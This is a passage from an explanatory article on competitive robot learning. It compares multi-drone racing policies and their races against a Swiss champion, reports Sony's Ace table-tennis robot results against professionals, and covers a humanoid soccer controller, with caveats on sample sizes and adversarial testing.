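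The team then ran the policies on 32-gram drones with no further training, while 25 cameras around the room tracked both drones. On the figure-eight track, real and simulated average speeds differed by 0.43 metres per second for the policy trained to win and by 0.76 for the solo progress policy. The policy trained to win also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real track with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that a rival has the same effect as deliberately choosing difficult simulator settings. They did not test this, and the two policies also had different rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

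### A blocking manoeuvre and three draws

The reward has no term for blocking, but the drones learned to do it. In one real race between two drones trained to win, the leader was only slightly ahead as they approached a gate. It took a wide line, which forced its rival to the outside and into the gate's frame. This is a single example, so it does not show how often blocking works. The policy also learned to take risks only when it had a rival to beat. Once the rival had crashed, the policy's average speed on the complex track fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and its speed at the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4.

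In races on the real figure-eight track, an erratic opponent caused more trouble than a fast one. Each pair of policies raced three times. The policy trained on progress and overtaking transferred badly from simulation and consistently lost to two of the other policies, but it drew all three races against the policy trained to win because both drones crashed. In two of those races, the drone trained to win had a clear lead before it crashed, and in the third, the drones crashed at the start as both rushed for the central gate. Because of these draws, the policy trained to win had an average win rate on the track no higher than that of the solo progress policy, which it had beaten in direct races.

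Crashing from a clear lead is stronger evidence of a weakness than the three draws, because a good policy should be able to protect a lead against such a poor opponent. The draws alone would not prove that the policy was exploitable, since a draw is not a bad result in an even race. The cause was probably opponent behaviour that was missing from the policy's training, as with the simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay on the ground, although this rival was not trying to cause a crash.

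### A league of racing drones

In a race between two drones, the one behind has little effect on the leader, so the race soon becomes a contest of lap times. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) give this reason for studying larger races in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In those races, several drones compete for the same narrow gates and disturb one another's air. They trained a single policy in simulated four-drone races and then flew it without further training.

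One drone learns at a time. In three out of four training rounds, its opponents are earlier versions of itself. The system saves a version every 100 rounds, about 55 in total, and picks the kth version with probability proportional to k^0.9. By the end, the newest version is about 37 times as likely to be picked as the oldest, and roughly 73% of the picks come from the newer half. Older versions still appear often enough that the learner does not forget how to race against them.

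In the remaining rounds, opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these trained alone and ignore other drones, so they fly the fastest line even if another drone is in the way. The other 16 are copies of four drones that learned together, saved at various stages of training. The pool provides experience that self-play alone might not, because past copies of a careful racer would rarely ignore their rivals.

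The number of rivals can vary from race to race, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed length. One solution is to give the network a list with a slot for each possible rival and fill the empty slots with zeros. The network's output can then depend on which rival happens to be in which slot. Geles and colleagues instead use an attention encoder. It converts the relative position and velocity of rival j into two lists of numbers, a key k_j and a value v_j, and combines the values as

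z = Σ_j w_j v_j, with w_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i),

apart from a scaling constant. Here q is a query, a list of numbers that the network learns, and the encoder has four of them. The weights add up to 1, so a rival that is about to cross the drone's path can have a large influence and a distant one very little. Swapping two rivals changes nothing, because a sum does not depend on order, and z has the same length for one rival or seven. When the team used the zero-filled list instead, the drones crashed into gates more often than into one another. The poorly organised information about rivals had disrupted basic flying.

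Unlike Pasumarti and colleagues, the team kept the progress reward and made the bonus for race position small. Ignoring discounting, a drone earns roughly 225 points for covering the three laps, but leading a 16-second race throughout earns only about 6 points more than always being last. A collision directly subtracts only about 1 point, but it usually ends the race, so a drone that crashes halfway loses more than 100 points of future progress reward. The drones therefore gain much more from finishing than from winning, and their game is far from zero-sum.

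### Racing a Swiss champion

Geles and colleagues tested the policy against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. Both sides flew identical 220-gram drones at up to 22 metres per second. Each race had three laps, and the main measure was race completion, the share of the 21 gates a drone passed before crashing.

| Contest | Completion, trained drones | Completion, Schaepper |
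|---|---|---|
| Each flying alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper, 5 races | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper, 4 races | 92% | 58% |
| Four drones without a human, 3 races | 91% | Not present |

The 53% is the share of gates Schaepper passed in the five one-on-one races (56 of a possible 105), not the share of races he finished. The trained drones finished ahead of him in every race except one, where two of them collided and he came second.

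Geles and colleagues conclude that human pilots take more risks when they fall behind, while the trained policy keeps its safety margins. Schaepper agrees that a bad start forces a pilot to take riskier lines. His own slow starts explain much of the result. In solo flights, his best three-lap time was 1.04 seconds slower than the policy's, and his best first lap was 1.09 seconds slower. Over a single lap with a flying start, he was almost as fast as the policy, at 5.19 seconds against 5.10. He therefore usually had to overtake drones that were flying at nearly his top speed.

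The policy also received the position and velocity of every drone from a system of 42 cameras, while Schaepper saw only the video from his own drone. He reported that tightly packed groups made it hard to anticipate and plan overtaking. The complete system beat one excellent pilot, but the races don't show how much of its advantage came from better judgement rather than better starts and better sensing.

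### Winning more often and crashing more often

The large comparisons between training methods took place only in simulation. In 64,000 four-drone races, policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, compared with 4.96 for league-trained policies. The policies trained alone crashed most often and failed to finish most of their races, but still took more first places than policies from any other method. League-trained policies completed more of the course and seldom came last.

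Geles and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who cares only about winning might therefore choose the policy that crashes most. Its success probably depends on the other drones giving way, as in the game of chicken. When four copies of a solo-trained policy raced one another, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. A high win rate in a mixed field therefore does not make such a policy safe to use in large numbers.

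In races of one to eight drones flying copies of the same policy, the average crash rate was 23.3% for league-trained policies and 78.0% for solo-trained ones. The paper's headline figure is a halving of collisions, but these averages amount to a 70% reduction in crashes. League-trained drones completed about 90% of the course in races of four, the number they had trained with, but only 56% in races of eight. Drones that had learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when copies of one of them raced each other, completion fell to about 60%. They had adapted to their particular partners, as the players in the laser tag experiment had.

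The mixed races gave the league method some advantage, because its training pool and its test opponents both included solo-trained and jointly trained policies. No solo-trained drone flew in the physical races, so those races do not confirm the reduction in crashes on hardware.

### How Ace learns table tennis

Table tennis is closer to a zero-sum game than racing is, because one player loses every point the other wins. Sony's robot Ace plays it with an eight-jointed arm. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the robot tracks the ball and measures its spin with nine ordinary cameras and three event-based sensors, which respond only to changes in the image. The system reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told Euronews (2026) that the team wanted a fair contest, in which the robot would win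 through decisions, tactics and some skill. The arm's speed and reach may be comparable to an athlete's, but the robot still reacts much faster.

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation. Like the joint critics described earlier, its critic had more information than the policy during training. The critic received perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy had to act on realistic sensor readings.

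The simulated opponent was mainly a source of incoming balls. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains that, for the 2026 matches, the team added shots recorded in the 2025 matches and in practice against professionals, so Ace trained on balls that strong players had hit. However, recorded shots don't change in response to Ace's play. If a player finds a shot that Ace handles badly and repeats it, Ace faces a different mix of shots, which its training may not have prepared it for.

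Sony's solution is to play stronger opponents, record their shots and train again. This also exposed errors in the simulator. When opponents began to hit harder smashes, the team discovered that its physics model overestimated air drag on very fast balls. Professional shots left Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for moving early to where it would meet the ball. The reward is based on the ball's flight, so it does not teach Ace to guess what a player will do next.

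Ace chooses at random among nine skills during a match to make its shots less predictable. Each skill combines a direction (left, middle or right) with a type of spin (backspin, topspin or unrestricted). In 2025, Ace needed separate networks to produce enough variety, but a single network now performs all nine skills. Sony also searched for varied serves and mirrored them so that Ace could serve from either side.

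Randomising has the same purpose here as the runner's coin toss, but the probabilities matter. Suppose a strong shot wins the point 80% of the time when the opponent doesn't expect it and 40% when they do, while a weaker shot wins 60% and 0% in the same two cases. Always playing the strong shot guarantees 40%. Choosing evenly between them also guarantees only 40%, because the opponent can always prepare for the weaker shot. Playing the strong shot three times in five guarantees 48%. Sony AI describes the random choice as a way to add variety, not as the solution of a game, so Ace's shots may be varied without being hard to exploit.

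### Ace's results from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, the table tennis robot Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players had at least ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, although it won one game in those two matches, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press release for the paper in *Nature*. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports that Ace beat two elite players and one of two professionals in December 2025.

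Between February and April 2026, Ace faced eight current or recently ranked professionals and won 17 of 24 best-of-three matches.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date | Ace's match win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | Women's 195 | 17 February | 100% |
| Shiomi | Women's 32 | 26 February | 75% |
| Ono | Men's 296 | 4 March | 0% |
| Shiomi | Women's 32 | 18 March | 100% |
| Okano | Men's 179 | 18 March | 100% |
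| Kihara | Women's 13 | 25 March | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 25 March | 33% |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | 25 March | 50% |
| Hirano | Women's 5 | 21 April | 100% |

These are strong results, and a large improvement in one year. The rankings are the players' career bests, and several players now rank well below their best or are unranked. The matches up to 18 March followed official rules but had no external umpires.

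Six of Ace's seven losses were to men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic team silver medallist, estimated after losing that Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men. She reasoned that men with more power or better serves could break through its defence. Sony's measurements are consistent with part of this explanation. Ace now hits about as fast as the professionals but cannot match their heaviest spin.

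World ranking alone does not predict who beats Ace. Ono had the lowest career-best ranking of the four men and won all his matches, while Okano lost all of his. Ono's style may work well against Ace, or Ace may have improved in the two weeks between their sessions. With so few matches, chance could also explain the difference.

All eight players were new to Ace. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions and expectations, and could not do so with a robot. She also found its shots hard to predict because it moves into position early and stops before it hits. These difficulties might shrink with practice. Shiomi was the only one of the eight to play a second session, and she did worse in it, but one player's return after three weeks is weak evidence of what regular practice could achieve.

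Sony could study every match and retrain its robot, Ace. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, says new opponents sometimes reveal flaws that earlier ones did not, and that a player's warm-up, fatigue and confidence can change the result from day to day. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says the research published in *Nature* concentrated on hitting the ball skillfully, and that tactics and strategy could still improve. The matches are therefore better evidence of Ace's strokes than of its tactics against an opponent who studies it.

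### A humanoid shoots against a human goalkeeper

In August 2026, news reports such as Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026) described a robot that had trained in simulation and then scored against a human goalkeeper. The reports covered *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025). *Science Robotics* published the study on 19 August 2026, according to Caijing's *加速进化机器人登顶Science Robotics人形机器人特刊* (2026).

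The robot, a Booster T1 about 1.2 metres tall, finds the ball with a camera on its head. In informal matches against a human goalkeeper, it kept following the ball and shooting, and "occasionally" scored. The paper does not give the number of shots or goals, so the robot's success rate can't be compared with a human player's.

The policy also receives no information about the goalkeeper, only about the ball, the goal and the robot's own body, so it cannot choose the side that the goalkeeper has left open. In training, the simulator sometimes moved the ball suddenly or pushed the robot to imitate interference by other players, but these disturbances were random rather than chosen to make the robot fail. A goal against a person therefore shows that the robot can keep playing when somebody moves the ball, but not that it can outwit a defender.

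Its main achievement is shooting well with imperfect vision. In 10 tests per position on the real robot, with no goalkeeper, it scored 80% to 90% from positions near the goal and 60% to 70% from further back. The policy combined one second of past observations, which reduced the error in its estimate of the ball's position from 34 to 19 centimetres. It took about 1.5 seconds to reach and kick a ball 1.5 metres away in any direction, compared with two to five seconds for a hand-programmed rival.

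An opponent could learn to exploit the robot's dependence on seeing the ball by stepping between the ball and the camera at the right moment. In simulation, the robot still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials when the ball disappeared from view for up to 0.3 seconds just before the kick. With longer interruptions, it failed to kick the ball about 40% of the time. The real robot lost track of the ball after an interruption of about 0.6 seconds and started turning to search for it.

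Tsinghua University's team also used the controller in the system that won the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025 and the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. The team scored 76 goals and conceded 11 across the two competitions. These matches were a more demanding test than the games against the goalkeeper because the robots had to rely on their own sensors and computers, and the opposing teams were trying to win. But the score also depends on the system's other software and the quality of the opposing teams, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the controller cannot respond to opponents.

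### Few trials and little time to prepare

With three races per pairing, even a perfect score leaves much uncertainty about the drone's chance of winning. A drone with only a 37% chance of winning each race would win three in a row about one time in twenty, and one with a 55% chance would win five in a row about as often. These calculations treat the races as independent, but several races against one pilot on one track provide less information than the same number against different pilots. Ace's 24 matches in 2026 likewise involved only eight people.

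External sensing makes these contests easier because an opponent cannot hide from the cameras by flying behind a gate or block their view by standing in the way. Both drone teams and the humanoid boxing tests used cameras around the room, and Ace's cameras also give it a view that no player has. Geles and colleagues added noise and missing observations during training, but they note that a drone with its own camera would often see only some of its rivals. Wang's humanoid relies on its own camera but does not use it to track opponents.

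None of the human opponents had long to look for weaknesses. Schaepper knew the track from earlier experiments and had two hours of practice, then flew nine recorded races against the drones. The simulated attackers that defeated the 2017 wrestlers and runners each trained for 20 million steps. At the drones' rate of 50 decisions per second, that many steps would take about 25,000 three-lap races, or more than four and a half days of continuous flying. A person can learn from far fewer attempts than a neural network, but nine races leave little time to find an unusual tactic and practise it.

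Researchers could instead do most of the search in simulation, then fly the attacker's most successful manoeuvres against the real drone, ideally with light, replaceable hardware. Shi and colleagues took this approach with their four-legged robot, but neither drone team did. For Ace, a simulated attacker could choose the speed, spin and placement of every shot, within limits measured from professionals. A ball-launching machine or a human player could then try the most damaging sequences on the real robot.
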